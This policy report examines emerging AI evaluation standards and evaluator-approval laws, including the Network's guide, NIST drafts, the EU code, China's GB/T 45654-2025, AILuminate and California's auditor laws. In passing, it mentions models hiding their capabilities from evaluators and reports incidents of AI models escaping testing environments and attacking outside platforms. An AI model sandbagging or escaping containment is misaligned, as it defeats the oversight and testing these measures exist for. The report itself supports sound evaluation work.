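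With three possible centres, several regional lock-ins are more plausible than a single global one. In Arthur's model, every earlier user adds the same value to a test, wherever that user is. Suppose a laboratory gains 1 from each earlier user in its own region, where its customers are, and 0.1 from each user elsewhere. If 20 laboratories in its region use test A and 60 elsewhere use test B, then A is worth 20 to the laboratory and B is worth 6. The laboratory stays with A, although B has three times as many users. The regional clusters among privacy laws fit this pattern, and so do the American, European and Japanese driving cycles, which stayed separate for a long time.

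Several things make a clean split less likely, though. Developers don't want to pay for three sets of tests, the United States and the EU both belong to the Network, and China takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. In computer security, North American and European governments merged their rival criteria within a decade. The most likely division for AI is probably between China and a loose group around the United States and Europe, whose members share many methods but attach different legal consequences to the results.

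Several regional standards could expose more failures than a single standard. Three independent tests that each have a 60% chance of missing a fault would all miss it only about 22% of the time (0.6³). But if the American, European and Chinese tests all leave out Swahili, they are not independent, and all three would miss faults that appear only in Swahili.

### Countries that adopt standards they did not write

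Most governments will adopt rules on AI testing that others have drafted, and African countries show both the appeal and the drawbacks. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements. They found that all the strategies heavily emphasise economic development, but rated attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. These ratings are their own judgements of public documents, and a government may do more or less than its strategy promises. Iluobe and Selvan describe Africa as mainly a consumer of the most advanced AI, with limited representation in international discussions of AI rules.

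Data protection in Africa shows that a foreign law can become the model simply because it is ready before the regional one. By May 2023, 42 of 54 African countries had a comprehensive data protection law or a draft of one, according to Boshe and Goberna Caride's *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*. Kenya's 2019 act closely resembles the EU's GDPR. The African Union adopted its own data protection convention in 2014, but it didn't take effect until June 2023 because too few countries had ratified it. By then, many African countries had modelled their laws on Europe's.

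The African Union's convention requires governments to recognise the rights of local communities alongside those of individuals, but Boshe and Goberna Caride found that none of the national laws adopted so far reflects this. They see a poor fit between European law and societies that put more weight on the community, although almost every African constitution also protects individual privacy.

A law is also much easier to copy than to enforce. In bidt's comparison, Ghana and Brazil had the laws closest to the GDPR but were among the weakest at enforcing them. A country could likewise require every medical chatbot to pass a test but have no laboratory able to run it. It would then have to rely on foreign certificates.

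EU rules can reach African companies even if African governments don't copy them. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines business scenarios in four African countries and draws on the way the GDPR spread through contracts. For example, a European bank that buys software from a Lagos firm may ask it for the same documents that the AI Act requires of the bank. The scenarios show how such demands could arise, but not how often they do.

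Borrowing a standard is often sensible. A health ministry with three people working on AI can't write its own tests for every product, and a test from London may be much better than none. Borrowing also helps local companies that want to sell abroad. But it can cause problems when the original changes. Nigeria's data protection rules give the GDPR and European court rulings persuasive force on matters the Nigerian rules don't cover, so new European decisions can shape Nigerian law although Nigeria had no say in them. Chile and India had the opposite problem with the European driving cycle, which they still used years after Europe had replaced it. A ministry could partly avoid both problems by accepting the foreign test for what it covers and requiring a short test of its own for what it leaves out.

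## What the first AI evaluation standards actually prescribe

A rule about testing can govern how an evaluator works or what the test contains. "Keep a record of every answer" is a process rule, while "Ask these 1,000 questions in English and pass any chatbot that gets 85% right" fixes the content. If two laboratories could both follow a rule and still run completely different tests, it is a process rule, and it alone can hardly lock anyone into a test format.

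Most of the documents that public bodies issued in 2025 and 2026 contain mainly process rules. The clearest exception is a Chinese national standard, which sets the number of questions, the sample size and the pass mark.

### The Network's guide to automated tests

The Network's July 2026 guide, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is written for third-party evaluators. It covers running existing tests on a model and having a program score the answers, mostly to measure what the model can do. It doesn't explain how to write a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out:

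- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- tests of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks
- expert assessments, in which specialists judge whether a model's work is up to professional standards
- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do
- human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with an AI system and without it

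The clinics in Nairobi could learn more from some of these than from an automated test. A propensity evaluation could measure whether the chatbot tends to reassure people who should be worried, and an uplift evaluation could measure whether parents make better decisions with it than with an internet search. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it suggests combining them with other methods.

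If the London laboratory followed the guide, it would first define what it wanted to measure, such as the chatbot's ability to recognise when a sick child needs a doctor. It would then look for public benchmarks and check their construct validity, meaning whether they measure that ability. It would read some of the questions to consider whether they were too easy or might have been in the model's training data. After a few small trial runs, it would run the full test, save every answer and read some of them for signs that the model had misunderstood or cheated.

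The guide's most specific numbers concern how to divide the questions. Evaluators often adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs as well as it can, which is called capability elicitation. If they do this on the questions used for the final score, the score will be too high. The Network therefore suggests two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for making these adjustments and 20–30% for the final score. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions usually matters more.

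With the Dublin company's 1,000 questions, about 250 would be left for the final score. For a score of 92%, the 95% margin of error would be roughly

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 250) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But if only 100 of the 1,000 questions were in Swahili, about 25 of those would be left. A Swahili score of 50% would then have a margin of about 20 points. The laboratory could hold back more of the Swahili questions, but it would have to think of that itself.

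The guide opens by noting that people develop and use AI in many languages, but it gives no advice on which languages to test. It recommends that a test resemble real use in its prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty. A careful evaluator would infer that a chatbot for Swahili speakers needs a Swahili test, but someone who tested it in English could still claim to have followed each specific recommendation.

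The advice on automated graders has a similar gap. The Network sensibly wants evaluators to compare a grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample of answers, but it doesn't specify that the sample should include every language in the test. If the people checking the grader read only English answers, they won't find out whether it can tell good Swahili advice from bad.

The Network also warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". A program can easily tell whether the chatbot picked answer C, but it is much harder to score whether a frightened mother would understand the chatbot's advice and act on it. The warning is a good one, but the guide still gives evaluators far more practical help with the first kind of test than with the second.

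The guide's software examples are Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both include many public benchmarks. Evaluators are free to use other software, and measuring actual use can show how many do. But a small team will be tempted to start with the benchmarks already installed.

The guide has no scheduled revision date. UK AISI expects the members to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents. These would extend the guidance to more kinds of testing but wouldn't necessarily change the existing advice.

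### NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift

The Network built its guide on NIST AI 800-2, the US draft on automated benchmarks, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the draft's practices as preliminary. They drew partly on the federal testing centre's work with leading American AI organisations. NIST asked readers which practices were already established, which were only emerging, and when other kinds of test would be more useful.

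In July the Network still cited the initial public draft, from which it had taken three test design principles: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. This early influence is at most weak lock-in, since the members could replace a voluntary guide without changing any law.

The comparability principle could make new methods harder to adopt. Under the Network's version, evaluators may vary the prompts when they want a model's best performance, but they should always score the answers the same way. If the London laboratory switched to a grader that handled Swahili better, its new scores would no longer be comparable with its old ones. However, under the guide, evaluators should also keep complete logs, which would let the laboratory run the new grader on the old answers and restore the comparison.

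A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 advanced models to demonstrate a statistical method that accounts for differences between questions as well as between models. In many cases the method estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. One of the three benchmarks used was Global-MMLU Lite, which has exam-style questions in more than a dozen languages. NIST's statisticians therefore already work with multilingual tests, although here they aimed to improve the statistics rather than set a rule about languages.

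The Network left out human uplift studies in July, but NIST had draft guidance on them four months later. The early focus on automated benchmarks may reflect the order in which guidance was written rather than a lasting preference. It would still matter if buyers wrote the first guide into their contracts before the later ones were ready.

### Appendix 3 of the EU's code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary too, but developers have a stronger reason to follow it. Doing so gives them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act and less paperwork, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. It could therefore cover the American developer whose model the Dublin company rents, but not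 the Dublin company's chatbot.

Appendix 3 of that chapter sets requirements for testing. According to the Network, evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the thing under test, rather than a software bug or leaked answers. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team can repeat the test and get much the same result.

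The appendix also requires elicitation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples, such as letting the model use tools, giving it more computing time or training it further for the task. Evaluators should match the effort that people trying to misuse the model could manage. They should also minimise the risk that the model deceives them by hiding what it can do.

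The meaning of "state of the art" changes over time, which is an advantage in a young field. A method that satisfied the code in 2025 might not satisfy it in 2028, even if the text stays the same. But developers still need to know what counts as state of the art this year, and they may point to what their competitors do or to a detailed guide such as the Network's. A flexible legal rule can help turn a voluntary guide into a de facto standard, because following the guide is an easy way to show that a method is respectable.

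Appendix 3 has no question set or common pass mark, and each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable under its own safety framework. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an outline for such frameworks based on the code. It includes safety margins and open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, because a fixed list of questions can reveal only the kinds of failure its writers thought of.

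The code could still make existing benchmarks more valuable. It requires developers to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. To claim the exception, a developer needs benchmarks that evaluators have also run on the earlier model, so a new test with no old scores is much less useful, even if it is better.

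The code's only official version is in English. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* provides AI-generated translations, with a request that readers report mistakes. Having only an English official text makes the code harder to comment on for people who don't read English well, though a company can still comply with it by testing in another language, such as Polish.

### China's question banks and pass marks

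China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, prescribes much more. Published by the Standardization Administration of China as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), it took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the system for registering such services with the authorities. A standards seller's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as "recommended", so it isn't compulsory in itself, but a company that wants to register a chatbot has an obvious reason to follow it.

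The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include violations of commercial rules, harm to people's health or privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The reference method for testing answers has four steps:

1. Build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks.
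2. Draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the model's answers.
3. Draw at least 1,000 at random and judge the answers with keywords, classification programs or similar tools.
4. Pass the model if at least 90% of the answers are free of the listed risks in both checks.

The assessor tests refusals separately. They build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer, then draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive topic.

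The standard provides no questions of its own. Two laboratories could write different ones, but both would have to cover the same risks in minimum numbers. Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 questions and each of the other 14 needs at least 20:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

This leaves the assessor to allocate 870 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted bank. The bank could include few questions on medical advice. If only 20 of the 2,000, or 1%, were about endangering someone's health, a model could get them all wrong and still pass. Separate clauses require companies to protect users of medical services in ways that suit the risk, but set no separate pass mark for medical answers.

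China's standard is stronger on language than the Network's guide because its question banks must cover every language the service supports. But it sets no minimum number of questions per language, and all languages share one 90% pass mark. As with pulse oximeters, the average can hide a failure. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled questions are in Swahili, a model could answer all of them unsafely and still pass by answering 96% of the rest safely. Applying the 90% mark to each language would catch this case, but 50 questions are too few to measure a rate near 90% precisely, since the margin of error would be about 8 points.

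The 90% mark is in the main text, while the sizes of the banks and samples and the exact refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", so an authority could accept another method with the same main pass mark. CSET, which published an English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

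In China's standard, the questions change more often than the rest of the test format. Assessors must update the question banks at least once a month and the list of forbidden keywords at least once a week. But the 2,000-question bank, the samples of 1,000 and the 90% mark were already in the February 2024 technical document from which the standard was developed, and they stayed the same through a public draft and the final revision. The committee may have kept them because they worked well, so this isn't proof of lock-in. Even so, Chinese companies have now had almost three years to build their testing around them.

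Some of those companies helped write the standard. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical. It also means the firms with the most to lose if the standard changes already sit on the committee that would change it.

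### ISO's testing series and a ready-made benchmark

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems in general. Part 2, a technical specification, applies an older family of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Under Part 2, testers identify a system's risks, choose methods that suit them, and document their plans and results. Other parts cover topics such as red-teaming, the analysis behind verification and validation, and the quality of systems that generate text from a prompt. A laboratory could follow Part 2 by testing a system in Swahili or English, or without testing language at all if the system only analysed X-rays.

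An ISO/IEC document can still have a wide effect because it gives laboratories, buyers and accreditation bodies in many countries the same vocabulary. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to give formal standards committees a starting point. The outline proposed an overarching framework to work alongside current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. If standards committees use the draft, American ideas about testing could reach countries that don't use NIST documents directly.

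AILuminate, by contrast, is a complete test. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released version 1.0 in December 2024. It isn't a formal standard, but it could become a de facto one if buyers ask for its grades. In the official test, a chatbot answers 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice. Several AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules. A second set of 12,000 prompts is for practice.

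A chatbot receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of its answers may break the rules, which is fewer than 12 of the 12,000. The other grades depend on how it compares with a set of reference models. A chatbot is "good" if its rate of bad answers is between half and one and a half times theirs. If the reference rate were 2%, the range for "good" would be 1–3%. If MLCommons later chose better reference models with a rate of 1%, the range would fall to 0.5–1.5%. The grades can therefore become stricter as models improve, whereas China's 90% requirement remains fixed unless the standard is revised.

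The first version was in English. MLCommons added French in February 2025 and tried out a Simplified Chinese version that May. Its original plans also included Hindi. This is good evidence that a benchmark can move beyond English fairly quickly when an organisation takes responsibility for it. But the original plans left out Swahili and most other languages. Each new language needs prompts that make sense to its speakers and graders that can judge the answers, so smaller languages are likely to wait longer.

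### NIST's custom tests and blind tests

NIST is also developing a method for organisations that need their own tests. The draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage process for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), with a worked example. An organisation starts with its own goals and designs a set of "events" and "tools" to produce data on what it wants to know. The result is an assessment for that organisation.

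The clinics in Nairobi might decide to judge the chatbot by whether sick children reach a nurse in time. They could have Swahili-speaking parents describe symptoms to it, ask nurses to rate its advice, and telephone the parents a week later. The London laboratory's multiple-choice test wouldn't measure any of this. However, the clinics would need people who could design the assessment, and evaluators in another country might not know how to compare the results with their own. A method this flexible is unlikely to lock anyone in, but organisations without the staff to use it may return to a ready-made benchmark.

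NIST's other programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), tests models on hidden data. Under its July 2026 road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute a dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST scores all the models on a task in the same way and publishes the results, with their uncertainty, on a leaderboard. Developers can't train on the questions because they never see them.

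AITE started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks or datasets over four phases. At launch it had results from only one model, and PYMNTS reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results because there are few tasks.

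Each AITE test has fixed content, but the collection can keep growing. Anyone who accepts the rules can offer a dataset, so a Kenyan hospital could propose a set of Swahili medical questions and see how leading models do on it. This would be a cheap way to expose faults that English tests miss. In the early phases, though, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which could count against a dataset that needs specialist graders. The data is also hidden, so Swahili speakers outside the programme couldn't read the questions and point out a bad translation.

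### What each instrument leaves open

| Instrument | Legal force | Method | Test language | Grader | Pass mark | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network guide | Voluntary | Automated use of existing tests | No advice | Program, with human checks | None | No date; more guides to come |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Automated benchmarks | Evaluator's choice | Depends on the benchmark | None | Open to comments until March 2026 |
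| EU code, Appendix 3 | Voluntary, but helps prove compliance | Valid, reproducible tests with state-of-the-art elicitation | No fixed list | Evaluator's choice | Developer's own risk limits | Requirement moves with the state of the art |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, and supports registration | Bank of 2,000 questions or more; samples of 1,000 or more | Every supported language, with no minimum share | People, and separately programs | 90% of answers; 95% and 5% for refusals | Questions monthly; no set date for the pass mark |
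| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 2 | Voluntary | Testing methods that suit the system's risks | Tester's choice | Tester's choice | None | Periodic ISO/IEC review |
| AILuminate | Private and voluntary | 12,000 hidden prompts | English first, then French and Chinese | Several AI models | Five grades | New versions from MLCommons |
| TEVV-Athlon | Voluntary draft | Four stages for building a test | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | Open to comments until October 2026 |
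| AITE | Voluntary programme | Common tests on hidden data | Depends on the dataset | Common scoring by NIST | None, but a public leaderboard | New tests in four phases |

Only GB/T 45654-2025 and AILuminate set both a common test structure and a common scale for results. The Chinese standard is closer to having legal force, while AILuminate is closer to fixing the exact questions. The other instruments leave so much open that their texts alone couldn't make evaluators worldwide use the same test.

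Process rules can still favour an established test, because they take less work to follow when others have already studied the test. Suppose the London laboratory needs five days to document a well-known English benchmark and check its grader, but 40 days to do the same for a new Swahili test. The same rules apply to both, but the laboratory will choose the English test unless a client pays for the extra 35 days. The Network also advises evaluators to consider whether others have published results on a benchmark, since these help with checking and interpretation. This advice is reasonable, but it gives older benchmarks another advantage.

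Other process rules make it easier to change tests. The Network recommends building tests from interchangeable parts, so that an evaluator can replace the grader without rewriting everything else. It also tells evaluators of advanced models to watch for benchmarks that have become too easy. Version labels show which edition of a test produced each result. These practices would be just as useful to an evaluator moving from English to Swahili.

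Fixing some of a test's content can be useful. Without a rule like China's on supported languages, a developer can leave a language untested because no one asked. The harm comes from fixing the wrong things, or so much that evaluators can't improve the test. A standard could require at least 200 questions in each language in which a company offers its product, with a separate score for each language. With 200 questions, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Evaluators could still choose their own questions and graders and replace them when they found better ones, but the clinics in Nairobi would see a Swahili score before they offered the chatbot to anyone.

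## Who may test: the first laws and schemes for approving AI evaluators

Governments are starting to draw up lists of approved AI evaluators, and California has gone furthest in the United States. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office called the first of their kind in the country, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Both lists are empty, so California can still decide how easy joining them will be.

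### California's designated organisations

The first law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. Companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals can apply, and must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state will therefore review these methods before approving an applicant, but two IVOs could use completely different tests.

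At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't set an application fee or require a minimum number of years in business or past audits, though the agency could add its own requirements. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

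An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The evaluator still has a financial reason to write a favourable report if it wants to be hired again. For example, if an annual assessment is worth $500,000, and the chance of being rehired next year is 90% after a favourable report but 50% after a critical one, the critical report would cost the evaluator $200,000 in expected income. Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say that they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in".

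The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and best practice change. As far as practicable, it must also align them with existing audit standards and accept reports that evaluators have already prepared for similar requirements. Regular revision works against lock-in, but alignment with existing standards could contribute to it. If a better way of testing medical chatbots appears in 2029, before any recognised standard mentions it, the agency will have reason both to adopt it and to wait, because the law doesn't rank the two duties.

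An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and lists any changes to its application. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, an IVO could apparently replace an English benchmark with a bilingual one and report the change afterwards. Methods would therefore be easier to change than under an accreditation that covers only one named test. But the law sets no expiry date for designation, whereas an early draft would have made approved bodies apply for renewal every three years.

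No company has to hire an IVO. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Another early draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. The weaker rule is better for people whom a test overlooks. If the Dublin company had its chatbot audited in English and a patient was harmed after asking in Spanish, the company could show the court the audit, but the patient's lawyer could point out that nobody had tested the Spanish answers.

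### California's register of auditors

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. A check on a complaints procedure that state law requires would count, but the London laboratory's test of whether the chatbot answers medical questions correctly might not. Many academics and independent testers could probably continue without registering.

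To register, an auditor mostly has to provide information. It must list the California laws it covers, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies, and describe its services in no more than 500 words. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid, though it can black out trade secrets. If something important changes, it has 90 days to update its entry.

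The annual fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. How much this limit protects small firms depends on how many auditors register. If the register cost $1 million a year and 400 auditors shared the cost equally, each would pay $2,500. If only 40 registered, each would pay $25,000, which a large firm would hardly notice but a team of four might not be able to afford. The agency could charge less than the maximum.

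The independence rules cover both firms and their staff:

- A firm may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign someone who had an important role in the audited work as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.
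- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

The last rule stops applying when the audit ends, so an auditor could apply for a job at the company the following week. An earlier draft would have imposed a 12-month wait. That would have given more protection against auditors writing favourable reports in the hope of a job, but it might have kept specialists out of auditing, since AI companies employ many of the people who understand these systems best.

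Licensed accountants and their firms have an easier route. If they follow their own profession's standards, they automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and the content of reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Lawmakers had a sensible reason for this, because accountants already have enforceable rules about conflicts of interest. But following those rules doesn't prepare an accountant to recognise dangerous medical advice. Meanwhile, a small group of machine-learning researchers has to build from scratch much of what an accounting firm already has.

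A registered auditor must also follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. This clause may shape testing more than any other in the two laws. A new Swahili test can't be widely recognised when it first appears, even if it is better than the alternatives. The wording allows the auditor to argue that no appropriate standard exists for Swahili, but citing an established English-language method would be safer.

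Every audit report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess. If the scope included all the chatbot's users and the auditor tested only English, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. This requirement apparently wouldn't apply if the company had limited the scope to English from the start. California has its own reasons to close this gap, since more than a quarter of Californians speak Spanish at home. Neither law mentions test languages or foreign evaluators. A laboratory in London or Nairobi could apply, but with no assurance that the agency would count its experience or its home country's accreditation.

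California may have its lists sooner than the laws require. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued nine days after signing the laws, requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027. The order does not change the date of the ban on unregistered audits, so auditors will have 13 months in which they can register but don't have to.

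### The argument over acting early

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, opposed both bills. In its letter on SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that California was creating official evaluators before deciding which AI systems needed an outside check or what the check should cover. It warned of "prematurely privileging particular methodologies", a concern close to lock-in.

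Its other main objection was that AI companies, which sell across borders, would face separate rules in each state. The association wanted one set of international rules from bodies such as ISO. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026) said that the two bills "put the cart before the horse". TechNet, another trade group, pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that states' ideas of best practice could be technically incompatible. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to set up an IVO system, according to PolicyRisk.

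Fragmentation would cost companies money, but it also gives some protection against lock-in, because evaluators with different methods are less likely to have the same gaps. California's duty to accept similar reports, if the agency applies it generously, reduces the cost of repeated evaluations without making every state use the same test.

The association also complained that SB 813 demanded too little of evaluators. The bill doesn't require applicants to have a record of similar work, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The concern about quality is fair, since a state designation could make a weak evaluator look trustworthy. But requiring a record of similar work would favour whoever got the first contracts. A team from Nairobi, for example, couldn't build that record if nobody would hire it for a first audit.

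Supporters thought lawmakers had to start with the evaluators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes four California bills that lost their requirements for independent audits. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what rules. On this view, California may wait a long time if it delays a framework until the profession matures, because firms have little reason to train auditors for work that nobody requires.

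The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, liked that the draft kept technical requirements out of the statute, where they could become obsolete before they took effect. That draft would have created an expert commission to write safety standards. Lawmakers later removed the commission and its power to set standards, so the enacted law relies more on the agency and on methods that evaluators propose. As a result, California is less likely to write a bad test into law, but nobody has a clear duty to develop a better one.

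Industry was divided over the bills. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, yet backed both laws when Newsom signed them, Xinhua reported. The head of BABL AI, a firm that already audits AI systems, testified in favour of an earlier version of AB 1405. Registration could help such a firm by discouraging amateurs, though this may not have been its motive. EY's association opposed the bills even though accountants stood to gain from the easier route the bills gave them.

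Events since September seem to partly support both sides. In November an expert report for the governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), followed dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their testing environments and attacked outside platforms. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The association had warned that voluntary audits could become expected, and within three months California was considering making them compulsory. Supporters could answer that they had hoped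 voluntary audits would come first and compulsory ones later.

### Illinois and the federal proposals

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires annual third-party audits of major developers of advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). According to the California committee's analysis, the bill passed by the Illinois legislature applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have substantially complied with the law.

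The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Its report must name the people involved, explain its methods and disclose conflicts of interest. State authorities can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. These rules govern how an audit is done, but the developer still chooses its auditor.

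Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors. A developer looking for an auditor in 2028 might well choose one that California has designated, because the designation would make the choice easy to defend. California's list, which will come without a duty to audit, could then become a de facto national list without any lawmaker having decided that it should. The firms that win the first Illinois contracts will also have experience to cite when they apply in California.

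In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a national version, the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and suspend those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their safety plans were adequate. By September federal legislation had stalled, and California's laws would probably preview what other states would do in 2027, according to MLex (2026).

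The laws for large developers deal mainly with catastrophes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and AI research that could speed up the other dangers. An evaluator could be excellent at testing for all four and still be unable to tell whether a chatbot gives good advice about a child's fever. If governments approve evaluators only for catastrophic risks, the clinics in Nairobi may still have to find and judge evaluators themselves.

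### The federal centre and the unpublished framework

The US government already has its own evaluator, CAISI, but there are reasons to doubt its independence. It is part of the Commerce Department and its mandate includes American dominance of AI standards, so it might find it awkward to publicise a serious fault in a leading American model. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it also has some of the same reasons as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with them.

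None of this proves that CAISI has changed a result. But the centre publishes no research, so outsiders have little to check, and it has no permanent leader to defend an unwelcome finding. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government, so the problem isn't unique to the United States, but political pressure is easier to notice when an evaluator makes its method public and reports regularly.

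The discussion draft would give even more functions to a single body, the federal centre, which would write voluntary standards, test models, license IVOs, receive their audits and discipline them. An IVO that thought the centre had missed something would have to criticise the body that controlled its licence. Congress could avoid this by giving testing and licensing to different agencies. California could do the same if its state government ever began testing models.

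The White House has not published its framework for testing models' hacking abilities. There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, since a developer could train its model on published questions and a detailed hacking test might help criminals. But NIST's programme of tests on hidden data shows that an evaluator can keep the questions secret and still publish its rules and results. If the rules are secret too, a laboratory that might want to do the testing can't find out what it would need, and another government can't tell whether a pass means anything for its own systems.

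### Approval schemes outside the United States

The European Union has begun by approving individual experts. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can formally warn the Commission about a risky general-purpose model, which allows the Commission to investigate. If a third of the experts agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain a developer's documents. The panel started on 1 June 2026 with 60 experts, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At least 80% must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association, and no country may have more than three.

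These limits allow at most 12 experts from the rest of the world. The other 48 or more must come from at least 16 countries, which is a good safeguard against any single European state dominating the panel. The limits do much less to secure expertise in Swahili, since someone who knows how people in Nairobi describe a fever would be competing with the rest of the world's AI experts for those 12 places.

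ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, applies to firms that certify whether a company's system for managing AI meets another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a certifier has competent auditors and sound procedures. The resulting certificate concerns how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records, so the Dublin company could earn one even if its chatbot gives bad advice in Swahili.

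Accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work, so this route is more open to foreign firms than a list tied to one state. It also suits firms that already certify companies' information security, because they have offices, procedures and clients and only need to add people who understand AI.

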